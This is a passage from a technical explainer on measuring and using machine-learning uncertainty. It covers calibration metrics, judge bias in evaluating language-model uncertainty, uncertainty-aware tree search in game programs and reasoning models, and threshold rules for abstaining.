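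Using too few bins causes the opposite problem, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out, as *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) notes. More bins can separate the two if the confidences differ. They can't help in this example, where a network has the same confidence in both subjects:

| Subject | Answers | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
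| History | 100 | 0.8 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Law | 100 | 0.8 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 | 0 |

The network is calibrated over all 200 answers but not over the history answers alone, so its confidence would mislead a historian who relied on it. Only testing each subject separately reveals the difference.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, make this point with a more extreme subgroup, the questions a model gets wrong. That choice is misleading, because even a perfectly calibrated weather forecaster looks overconfident if we count only the days that stayed dry after an 80% forecast of rain. The subgroups should depend on something known before the answers are checked.

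A different weakness of the AUROC is that it ignores the level of confidence. If every right answer gets 0.99 and every wrong one gets 0.98, the AUROC is a perfect 1, even though the confidence in the wrong answers is far too high. According to Ou and colleagues' survey, researchers evaluate most methods that use agreement among samples only on how well they rank answers, so a high published score does not necessarily mean that the confidence values are calibrated.

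Mixing easy and hard subjects can also inflate the AUROC. A model might get 90 of 100 arithmetic questions and 30 of 100 law questions right, and give every answer in a subject the same confidence, higher for arithmetic. Its AUROC would be 0.5 within each subject but 0.81 overall. Because the confidence depends only on the subject, it can't help a lawyer decide which of the law answers to check.

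A proper score rewards both calibration and accuracy, so a network can score well despite bad calibration. A network that is right 90% of the time but always gives a confidence of 0.99 is overconfident, yet its Brier score is 0.098. A perfectly calibrated network that is right 70% of the time, with a constant confidence of 0.70, gets a worse score of 0.21. Splitting the Brier score into uncertainty, resolution and reliability shows where the difference comes from.

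### Corrupted images

In the classic test on shifted data, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on ordinary images and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the median ECE over the corrupted versions of each data set, and the upper quartile, above which the worst quarter of them fall.

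| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the corruption increased. Temperature scaling was about as well calibrated as the ensemble when there was little corruption, but much worse on the most corrupted images. A test on clean images would therefore not have shown the main difference between them.

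Five networks gave most of the ensemble's benefit. To test whether the benefit came simply from having more weights, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters per layer. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and heavy corruption. This suggests that, at least for small image classifiers, the extra compute for an ensemble would not be better used on a larger network.

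The methods ranked differently on some other data. Variational inference did best on shifted handwritten digits, but the researchers had difficulty getting it to work on larger data sets such as ImageNet. They also tested predictions of ad clicks, simulating a shift by replacing some of the categories in the data with random ones. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction (a median of 0.391 against 0.385). The ensemble had the best Brier score, 0.366, but the ECE alone would not have shown this advantage, because the ensemble's ECE was 0.100, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 0.097.

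The best method in a comparison isn't necessarily safe. On DNA sequences that included unfamiliar bacteria, the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9.

### Unfamiliar questions for language models

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, ran a similar test on 19 ways of measuring a language model's uncertainty. For each method, they used 500 questions to choose a threshold that should catch a given share of wrong answers, such as 80%. They then measured how far the share it caught on 1,000 new trivia questions was from that target, and averaged the gap over targets from 0 to 100%. These are some of the results for Llama 3 8B:

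| Method | Threshold from trivia | From search questions | From mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| Probe of hidden activations | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

P(True) and semantic entropy look equally good with thresholds chosen on trivia, but with thresholds chosen on mathematics, P(True) misses its target by 25 percentage points on average and semantic entropy by 7. The effect of choosing thresholds on different data also depends on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy did slightly better with thresholds from the other data sets, while the error of a method that trains a small transformer to judge token probabilities rose from 0.048 to 0.289.

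Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompts. Adding typos or earlier chat messages made little difference to most methods. Telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation made many of them worse at detecting wrong answers, although methods that compare several answers were less affected. A test should therefore use the same system prompt as the finished product.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that one version of its method had a low expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar data, but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the researchers calibrated it on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on another. A version with a learned first stage performed better on unfamiliar data. When the language changed, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities.

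### When another model marks the answers

All these tests require deciding which answers are right. For free text, where the same answer can be worded in many ways, researchers usually grade answers automatically. They may count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, compare the meanings of the two numerically, or use a language model to grade the answer.

If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence scores, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose half the answers are right and the judge reverses one verdict in ten at random. A true AUROC of 0.9 is then measured as 0.82, and one of 0.7 as 0.66. The better method's AUROC falls more, but on average it remains higher.

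If a judge's mistakes in marking answers are correlated with the confidence scores, they can change how uncertainty measures rank. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that answer length often causes this correlation. The exact wording of a long answer has a low probability, and many word-overlap judges also mark long answers down. The probability then seems to predict errors, partly because both it and the judge's mark depend on length. Answer length alone did well as a measure of uncertainty under these judges, but it came last under language-model judges, which agreed best with people's verdicts on 450 answers.

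In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) distinguish two grading mistakes, marking a right answer wrong and marking a wrong answer right. How much either mistake matters depends on the method's confidence in the misjudged answer. Suppose a method gives four right answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four wrong answers confidences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its true AUROC is 1.

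| The judge's only mistake | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fails the right answer at 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fails the right answer at 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Passes the wrong answer at 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Passes the wrong answer at 0.1 | 0.8 |

The judge is right about seven of the eight answers in every row, so its accuracy doesn't show how much harm it does.

To measure the effect on real answers, Ilia and Aziz had people mark 100 answers for each of 12 combinations of a language model and a set of questions. They ranked seven uncertainty measures by AUROC using these labels, then ranked them again using automated judges. They graded the judges by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge passes wrong answers or fails right ones. Good judges scored above 0.7 and bad ones below 0.3. Averaging their results over the combinations gives:

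| Judges | Rank of the best measure (truly 1) | Change in its AUROC | Rank of the worst measure (truly 7) | Change in its AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.7 | −0.04 | 6.2 | 0.00 |
| Medium | 3.1 | −0.09 | 4.9 | +0.04 |
| Bad | 4.4 | −0.12 | 4.1 | +0.12 |

The bad judges' rankings gave almost no information about which measure was better, since a random order would give both an average rank of 4. Random mistakes can't explain the rise in the last row, because they would lower an AUROC towards 0.5. In one case, bad judges raised the worst measure's AUROC from 0.67 to 0.96.

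Good judges did much better, but not always well enough. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, stated confidence was the best measure, with an AUROC of 0.92, but this fell to an average of 0.81 when good judges marked the answers. Judges with similar F1 scores could also produce quite different rankings. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since there were only 100 answers per combination, though the results were similar where a second person marked the answers.

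Ilia and Aziz recommend marking a sample by hand and checking that the judge ranks the uncertainty measures in the same order as people do. Of the 67 papers in their survey, 61 used an automated judge, and only 14 of those did even the simpler check of comparing its verdicts with human ones.

Some tests of confidence work without knowing whether the answer is correct. A question such as "Where was the director of this film born?" can't be easier than the same question with the director's name supplied, so a model shouldn't be more confident on the first version. Matta and colleagues measured a reasoning model's confidence by the share of 16 samples that agreed, and found that it was higher for the harder version on 31% of such pairs. Chance accounts for some of this, since a share near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125 with 16 samples. The model's stated confidence failed the test on only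 4.9% of pairs, but mainly because it was nearly always close to 1. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that a confidence score is useful.

### A common benchmark for language models

Differences in judges, questions and models make published results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) tests many methods under the same conditions on question answering, translation, summaries and fact-checking. Its main measure is the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as a program rejects the most uncertain ones. The PRR is 0 if the method does no better than random rejection, and 1 if it always rejects the worst answers first. Like the AUROC, the PRR depends only on how the method ranks the answers, not on the level of confidence.

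The best method depended on the length of the answer. These results combine Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B:

| Method | 1–2 characters | 25–85 characters | Over 210 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the exact wording | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Similarity between pairs of samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.23 | −0.03 |

For very short answers, sampling repeatedly gains nothing over the probability the model has already computed. Vashurin and colleagues criticise other researchers for leaving this simple baseline out of their comparisons. For long answers, the extra samples are worth having. These figures are based on scores from AlignScore, a model trained to compare texts. Santilli and colleagues found that its scores were close to human judgments and unaffected by answer length.

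Vashurin and colleagues suggest that P(True) failed because the models were too small. Size can't be the whole explanation, because P(True) was the best of Ilia and Aziz's seven measures in three of their 12 combinations, with models of 7 and 8 billion weights. Those models had been through instruction training, unlike the ones in the table, and that difference may matter more than size.

For single claims in biographies, the best method overall replaces individual words with the model's other likely choices and checks whether the meaning changes. It had an AUROC of 0.74 on English text from Mistral 7B, compared with 0.65 for the probability the model gave the claim's wording. GPT-4 checked the claims, and it agreed with people on 98% of a sample in English but only 89% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese, so the results in those languages are less certain.

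The benchmark also tests ways of turning raw scores into confidences. A form of isotonic regression produced confidences much closer to the measured quality of the answers than simple rescaling did, with little effect on how the answers ranked by confidence.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The ECE rises as the number of bins rises | Chance differences in small bins | Use bins of equal size and compare with the ECE of a simulated, perfectly calibrated network |
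| The ECE is near zero, but one group of users sees too many confident mistakes | Overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in another | Test each group separately, and correct each one if there are enough labels |
| The ECE is low and the AUROC is near 0.5 | Confidence is right on average but doesn't distinguish between answers | Find a better confidence score, since rescaling won't help |
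| The AUROC is high and so is the ECE | The order is right but the scale is wrong | Fit a temperature or an isotonic regression |
| The AUROC is high overall but near 0.5 within each subject | The score only recognises easy subjects | Compare methods within subjects |
| The Brier score is good, but the plot shows overconfidence | High accuracy outweighs poor calibration | Look at the reliability term separately |
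| Confidence is calibrated in the test but not in use | The inputs have changed | Label new examples and refit the correction, or try an ensemble |
| A threshold catches fewer mistakes than planned | The questions used to set it differ from those in use | Reset it on questions from actual use, with the same system prompt |
| The best method changes with the judge | The judge's mistakes are related to confidence or length | Mark a sample by hand and choose a judge that reproduces the human ranking |

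## Using uncertainty in tree search

A chess or Go program can't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it searches part of the way and uses a neural network to estimate who is winning at the positions it reaches. It keeps these positions in a tree, with positions as nodes and moves as branches. A language model can search for the solution to a mathematics problem in the same way, with partial solutions as nodes and reasoning steps as branches. Both kinds of search compare many estimates, some much less reliable than others.

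### How AlphaZero chooses what to search

AlphaZero is DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. Its network has two outputs: a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value, which estimates the result of the game. For every move it plays, the program repeats these steps many times:

1. Start from the current position and follow the move with the highest selection score at each node, until the path reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
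2. Add that position to the tree and run the network on it once.
3. Go back up the path, including the new value in the running average for each move and adding one to its visit count.

The selection score of a move a is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through that move, P(a) is its policy probability, N(a) is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to all the moves at that node, and c is a constant. Here is an example with c = 1.5 and N = 90, where the values are chances of winning.

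| Move | Average value | Policy probability | Visits | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.89 |

The search tries B next because it has visited B so rarely. As visits to B add up, B's bonus shrinks, and the search will return to A unless B's average improves. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

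The exploration bonus depends on visit counts and the policy, and the selection rule ignores how reliable each value estimate is. A value of 0.5 has the same effect whether the network trained on thousands of similar positions or on none. Even if a network outputs separate probabilities for a win and a loss, they describe the outcome of the game rather than the reliability of the estimate, and the search reduces them to an average.

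Averaging over many visits reduces errors only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose 100 visits each give an evaluation whose error has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error is about 0.02. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 0.14 for the same number of visits. A correlation that high is plausible when one network misjudges the same feature of the board throughout a line of play.

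### Why the highest score is usually too high

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats a candidate's score as its true value plus an error. Even if the errors average zero across all candidates, the highest-scoring candidate's error is positive on average, because a positive error makes a candidate more likely to score highest. If all the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent draws from the same bell curve, the highest score is too high by the following amounts on average.

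| Candidates | Average excess, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If each candidate's true value is 0.6 and the error is 0.1, the best of four candidates would appear to be worth 0.70 and the best of 100 would appear to be worth 0.85. A larger search therefore raises the program's estimate even when it has found nothing better.

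The damage is greater when some scores are less reliable than others, because picking the highest score favours the less reliable ones. Suppose a correct step has a true value of 0.7 and an error of 0.05, and there are 20 wrong steps, each with a true value of 0.5 and an error of 0.2. The highest score among the wrong steps will be about 0.87 on average, so one of them will usually win.

The excess would disappear if each score were the expected true value given everything known about the candidate. Suppose the true values vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the error also has a standard deviation of 0.1, then on average half of a score's distance from 0.5 is error, and a score of 0.9 should become 0.70. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.2, four-fifths of the distance is error, and the same score should become 0.58. This correction requires an estimate of the size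 of the error for each candidate.

### Confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

Statisticians usually study exploration using the example of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Suppose machine A has paid out on 60 of 100 plays and machine B on one of two. Although A has paid out at a higher rate so far, B's true rate could easily be higher than A's.

An upper confidence bound adds a margin for uncertainty to each average, and the player picks the machine with the highest total. In the standard version, the total for a machine with n plays out of t is

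average + √(2 ln t / n)

This gives 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90 for A and 0.50 + 2.15 = 2.65 for B, so the player tries B. If B turns out to be bad, its average and its margin both fall, and the player soon goes back to A.

Thompson sampling draws one plausible payout rate for each machine from its posterior and plays the machine with the higher draw. If every payout rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, B's draw is higher about 36% of the time. The probability of playing each machine therefore equals the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

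A search can use Thompson sampling with a neural network by picking one ensemble member, or one random dropout mask, and scoring all the candidates with it. Using the same weights for every candidate matters because an error that affects all their scores equally then doesn't change their order.

AlphaZero's exploration bonus shrinks as a move is visited more, like an upper confidence bound. Visit counts are enough for slot machines, where each play is a fresh draw from the same machine, but they are a poorer guide when a network supplies the values. A more refined bound uses √(2V ln t / n) plus a small correction, where V is the variance of the move's results so far, n is its number of visits and t is the total number of visits. Moves with consistent results therefore get less exploration. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Weichart, 2025) adds variance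 to rules like AlphaZero's. This variance still doesn't measure the network's error. If the network overrates every position that follows from a move by the same amount, the results will look consistent but be wrong.

### How KataGo weights its evaluations

KataGo is an open-source Go program that builds on AlphaZero's methods. Its network has an extra output that predicts how wrong its evaluation of a position is likely to be. During training, this output learns how far the network's evaluation tends to be from the search's evaluations of that position and the ones shortly after it. The search then gives less weight to evaluations with a large predicted error.

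For example, a move might lead to two positions, one with a value of 0.60 and a predicted error of 0.05, and the other with a value of 0.30 and a predicted error of 0.20. The plain average is 0.45. A standard statistical rule, simpler than KataGo's own, weights each value by 1 divided by its squared error. The weights are then 400 and 25, and the average is 0.58.

The predicted error is much like the variance from a network that predicts a normal distribution. It should be large in the middle of a fight, where evaluations change a lot from move to move, and small in a settled endgame. Like that variance, it takes very little computation, but it may be too small in a position unlike any in the training games, where a warning would be most useful.

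According to KataGo's *Releases* page, version 1.9.0 was perhaps 75 Elo stronger than the previous version with the same networks, which means winning about 61% of games against it. The developer lightvector's 2021 announcement, *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, also gives a figure of about 75. Both figures combine all the changes to the search, so error weighting alone probably contributed less. A later change let KataGo search a position only once when different move orders lead to it. This added between zero and nearly 100 Elo, depending on the hardware and the thinking time, so an improvement unrelated to uncertainty can matter as much.

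KataGo favors little-explored moves during the search, but it chooses the move to play using a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each move's value. KataGo's notes report that a smoother version of this bound gave a mild gain in strength at low visit counts.

Uncertainty can also guide training. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* describes a method that starts extra games from the most uncertain positions and tries the search's second-choice moves there. It then combines the results of these variations to get less noisy targets for the value output.

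### Scoring a language model's reasoning steps

For a language model, the network that estimates values is often a process reward model (PRM), a second language model with an extra output that scores a partial solution from 0 to 1. It learns from solutions in which each step has been labeled, either by people or by sampling many continuations of the step and counting how many reach the right answer. During a search, the first model writes several possible next steps, the PRM scores them, and the program continues from the best.

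In Song and colleagues' example from a competition mathematics problem, the PRM scored a step containing a calculation error at 0.85 and a correct step at 0.76. The researchers then used dropout to switch off different parts of the PRM and measured how much each score varied. The variance was 0.032 for the wrong step and 0.001 for the correct one.

| Step | Score | Standard deviation | Score minus one standard deviation | Score plus one standard deviation |
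|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Right | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

(No score can really exceed 1, so the 1.03 shows that one standard deviation is a crude margin here.)

A cautious rule, which subtracts the standard deviation from the score, picks the right step. An optimistic rule, which adds it, picks the wrong step by an even larger margin than the plain scores do. Caution would clearly be better if this were the final choice, because the mistake could not be corrected later. Optimism is more reasonable during the search, because the program can evaluate the uncertain step again or develop it a little further, and drop it if the score falls. Thompson sampling would be a compromise, choosing the right step about 31% of the time if the scores are normally distributed.

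Another of Song and colleagues' examples shows that being cautious too early can lead a search to discard correct steps. A correct step with unusual wording received a low score with a high variance. Subtracting a margin for uncertainty from that score would have made the program even more likely to discard the step, whereas an optimistic rule could have kept it for a second look.

### From the spread of scores to a search

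Song and colleagues' basic method treats each set of candidate steps as follows:

1. Score every candidate seven times with dropout switched on, and compute the mean and the spread of its scores.
2. Call a candidate uncertain if its spread is above a threshold of 0.003, and reliable otherwise.
3. Add a bonus to each uncertain candidate's mean. If the total is no more than 0.04 below the best reliable candidate's mean, score the candidate more times and update its mean.
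4. Divide the budget for new steps among all the candidates in proportion to e^(mean/0.2).

(The paper applies the threshold to the standard deviation, but then even the right step in the example would count as uncertain. A threshold of 0.003 makes more sense for the variance.)

In a second version, a small network trained by reinforcement learning adjusts the budgets and thresholds during the search. Its reward is 1 for a right answer, minus a small penalty for the computation used.

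In this method, the spread affects only which candidates get more scoring passes. The fourth step uses the mean, so if the wrong step in the example kept its mean of 0.85, it would get 61% of the new steps divided between the two candidates. More passes might lower that mean, since an average of seven scores with a standard deviation of 0.18 has a standard error of 0.07. But more passes only make the estimate of the PRM's average score more precise, so they can't reveal that the PRM consistently scores this kind of mistake too high. Subtracting one standard deviation from each mean before the fourth step, which the method doesn't do, would reduce the wrong step's share to 43%.

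The researchers tested 15 pairings of a model that writes the steps with a PRM, using search budgets of 4 to 256 candidate solutions. They used two sets of competition problems, MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2024. The table gives average accuracy, with DORA, the strongest of the five existing search methods they tested, for comparison.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | 68.8% | 13.6% |
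| Uncertainty with fixed settings | 70.6% | 15.9% |
| Uncertainty with a trained controller | 72.4% | 17.4% |

The paper's text gives 73.7% for the controller on MATH-500, but the individual results average 72.4%. The controller beat DORA for all 15 combinations on both sets of problems. The gains are modest, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score of a single run by 3.3 percentage points.

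To find out how much the uncertainty contributed, Song and colleagues removed it from the version with fixed settings. These are the accuracies on MATH-500:

| Model that writes the steps | PRM | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5-Math | 85.6% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Math-Shepherd | 80.4% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math-Shepherd | 57.7% | 64.5% |

The gain was smallest where the PRM and the writing model came from the same family. This fits the researchers' explanation that PRMs are less reliable on steps unlike their training data, although three pairs are too few to establish it. Some of the improvement may also come from averaging, because the version with uncertainty averaged at least seven passes per candidate, while the version without it scored each candidate once. The researchers could have measured this effect by testing a version that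 averaged seven passes but ignored their spread.

### Why uncertainty is cheaper in the scorer

In Song and colleagues' set-up, generating an average step of 56 tokens took 571 milliseconds, while one scoring pass with dropout took 32. Scoring is faster because the PRM can read a finished step in one forward pass, while the writing model needs a pass for every token. Using seven scoring passes instead of one raises the time per candidate from 603 to 795 milliseconds, or by 32%, if the passes run one after another. Generating the step with ten different sets of weights would take about 5,700 milliseconds.

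This avoids much of the computation and memory that a Bayesian language model needs, because the program keeps one set of weights for the writing model and one for the PRM, and uses dropout to vary the scores. However, it measures only uncertainty about the scores, not whether other plausible writing models would have proposed different steps.

Song and colleagues accounted for the extra passes when they compared accuracy. They treated one generated step as equal to 18 scoring passes and gave the other methods more candidates so that every method used the same amount of compute.

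### What the regret proof assumes

Song and colleagues also give a proof that accounting for uncertainty limits the harm from unfamiliar steps. They measure this harm as regret, the loss compared with always choosing the best candidate.

They start with a search that trusts a single score. Suppose each set of candidates has a probability ε of including an unfamiliar step. When it does, the search chooses wrongly with a probability of at least ρ, and each wrong choice lowers the chance of a right final answer by at least Δ. After T choices the expected loss is at least

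T × ε × ρ × Δ

With ε = 0.2, ρ = 0.3 and Δ = 0.1, ten choices lose 6 percentage points and twenty lose 12.

In the uncertainty-aware version, the search scores each candidate with Kₜ sets of weights drawn from the posterior at choice number t, and picks the candidate with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln t / Kₜ)

The proof shows that if Kₜ grows at least in proportion to t, the loss grows no faster than ε√(T ln T), which is slower than T.

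However, the bonus in this formula is the same for every candidate, so the search always picks the one with the highest average score, as it would without the bonus. (In the practical method, only uncertain candidates receive the bonus, which makes the search more likely to look at them again.) The better result comes from averaging more and more scores, and from assuming that the scores are unbiased, meaning that their average over the posterior equals the true value.

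That assumption is least plausible where the proof needs it most. The training data say little about unfamiliar steps, so nothing forces the errors of different weight settings to cancel out. Dropout makes this worse, because all its variations come from one trained network and can share its mistakes. If the average may be wrong by up to b, the same argument limits the loss from an affected choice to

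2√(2 ln t / Kₜ) + 2b

Only the first part shrinks as Kₜ grows. Over T choices, the second part adds up to 2εbT, which again grows in proportion to T.

The guarantee is also too loose to be useful for solutions of realistic length. With ε = 0.2 and Kₜ = t, the main term of the bound passes 1, the most a probability of success can fall, at the fourth choice. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the proof is.

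### Fewer branches where the candidates agree

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to save computation. Huang, Lyu and colleagues found that language models often fill a search tree with near-copies of the same reasoning. On school mathematics problems, most continuations from the same partial solution had a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means that the vectors (lists of numbers) representing two texts point in the same direction. More similar continuations tended to reach fewer different answers.

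Their method measures how much the candidates for the next step differ before paying to develop them:

1. Generate four candidate steps and represent each by the model's internal activations at its last token.
2. Average 1 minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of candidates.
3. Rescale this spread so that, among the partial solutions under consideration at that point, the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
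4. If the result is below 0.5, keep only the two candidates with the highest values and give each one two new steps instead of four. Otherwise leave the search unchanged.

When the candidates agree, this reduces the number of new steps from 16 (4 × 4) to 4 (2 × 2). The spread determines only how many candidates to develop, and these are chosen using a PRM or the model's own token probabilities. In the Monte Carlo tree search that Huang and colleagues tested, visit counts still control exploration.

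These are some of the results for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights. Beam search is the simpler of the two searches.

| Search | Source of values | Problems | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | Token probabilities | MATH-500 | 134,000 | 14,000 | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | PRM | MATH-500 | 28,000 | 18,000 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
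| Beam search | Token probabilities | MATH-500 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Token probabilities | AIME 2024 | 63,000 | 44,000 | 26.7% | 23.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | PRM | AIME 2024 | 66,000 | 46,000 | 16.0% | 20.0% |
| Beam search | Token probabilities | AIME 2024 | 34,000 | 25,000 | 33.3% | 40.0% |

The saving of about 90% in the first row is unusually large, and much of it is due to the wastefulness of the original search. Beam search used 10,000 tokens and was nearly as accurate on the same problems. Savings on MATH-500 and AIME were more typically 25% to 50%. Accuracy on AIME rose in some settings and fell in others, including two of the four with Llama 3.1 8B, but many of these differences amount to one or two problems out of 30.

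The method can also work without access to the model's activations. For GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues used the variance of the PRM's scores across the candidate steps. Tokens on MATH-500 fell from 38,000 to 23,000, and accuracy fell from 68% to 67%. Song and colleagues' method instead uses the variance of a single step's scores under dropout.

The spread is not a calibrated probability. Raw values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 become 0, 0.33 and 1 after rescaling, and so do 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A partial solution can therefore count as certain just because the others under consideration vary more. As with semantic entropy, a model that makes the same mistake every time will also look certain, and the method will then search less for an alternative.

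Huang and colleagues support the budget rule with a calculation of how many samples it takes to estimate the entropy of the model's final answer. If R is the largest possible entropy, e is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it, a sufficient number is

n = (2v/e² + 2R/(3e)) × ln(2/δ)

where v is an upper limit on how much the remaining entropy varies between candidate steps. With ten possible answers, an error of 0.5 nats and a 10% chance of exceeding it, this gives 10 samples when the candidates are identical and 41 in the worst case. The actual method uses two or four, so the formula supports spending less where candidates agree but not the particular numbers.

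The method also assumes that steps with similar representations leave similar uncertainty about the answer. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when two steps differ only by a digit or a minus sign, a common mistake in mathematics. They don't bound how often the method discards a correct branch.

### Calibrating the process reward model

A search that chooses how many solutions to generate for each question needs scores that mean what they appear to mean. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the number of independent attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one right answer is

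n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

That is 5 attempts for p = 0.5 and 29 for p = 0.1. Suppose half the questions are of each kind and a PRM can't distinguish them. Its best single estimate is 0.3, which leads to 9 attempts for every question. Each harder question then has only a 61% chance of getting at least one right answer.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) addresses this by fine-tuning a PRM with quantile regression. The training target for each partial solution is the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer. The PRM learns several quantiles of this success rate, so a program can set its budget from a low quantile. In the example, using a success rate of 0.1 would give the harder questions the 29 attempts they need but waste 24 on each easier one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution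 into another, to predict a distribution of future rewards. It also aims to reduce wasted computation.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) compares some possible corrections. Its method, BayesianPRM, trains an ensemble of scorers on 80% of the data, then uses the other 20% to train a second network that learns how reliable their scores are. The other methods included a PRM trained with quantile regression, and an ordinary PRM corrected with temperature scaling or isotonic regression on the same 20%. BayesianPRM gave the most accurate scores on every benchmark and the best overall results when the scores were used to choose answers. The corrections applied after training did worse than quantile regression on most measures.

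Temperature scaling can't help a program choose between candidates that each have a single score, because it keeps the scores in the same order. In Song and colleagues' example, a temperature of 2 would change the scores of 0.85 and 0.76 to 0.70 and 0.64, and the wrong step would still score higher. Temperature scaling can improve decisions that depend on the size of a score, such as how many attempts to make. To reverse the order of the two steps, the program needs information that their original scores don't contain, such as how much the members of an ensemble disagree about each step.

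## Using confidence to decide when to abstain

A search can explore further when its confidence is low. A system that has to reply to someone can instead abstain, by saying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. It needs a rule for how low its confidence must be before it abstains.

### The threshold rule

In a 1970 paper on recognition systems, C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer. The rule named after him is easy to derive. Suppose a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

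p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than t, so the best policy is to answer when confidence exceeds t and abstain otherwise. A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer corresponds to t = 0.5, a penalty of 3 to t = 0.75, and a penalty of 9 to t = 0.9.

At t = 0.75, an answer with a true probability of 0.8 earns 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 points on average. A model that assigns its answers a probability of 0.8 but is right only 60% of the time will also answer. It loses an average of 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 points per answer, so it would do better by never answering.

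Users can work out t from their own costs. As *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets out the rule, the system should abstain when the probability of an error exceeds

(cost of abstaining − cost of being right) / (cost of an error − cost of being right)

If a doctor's review costs £5, a wrong diagnosis costs £100 and a right one costs nothing, the system should answer only when its estimated chance of error is below 5/100, meaning its confidence is above 0.95.

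The rule assumes exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, but errors in confidence matter only when they move an answer across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as 0.96.

### Risk and coverage

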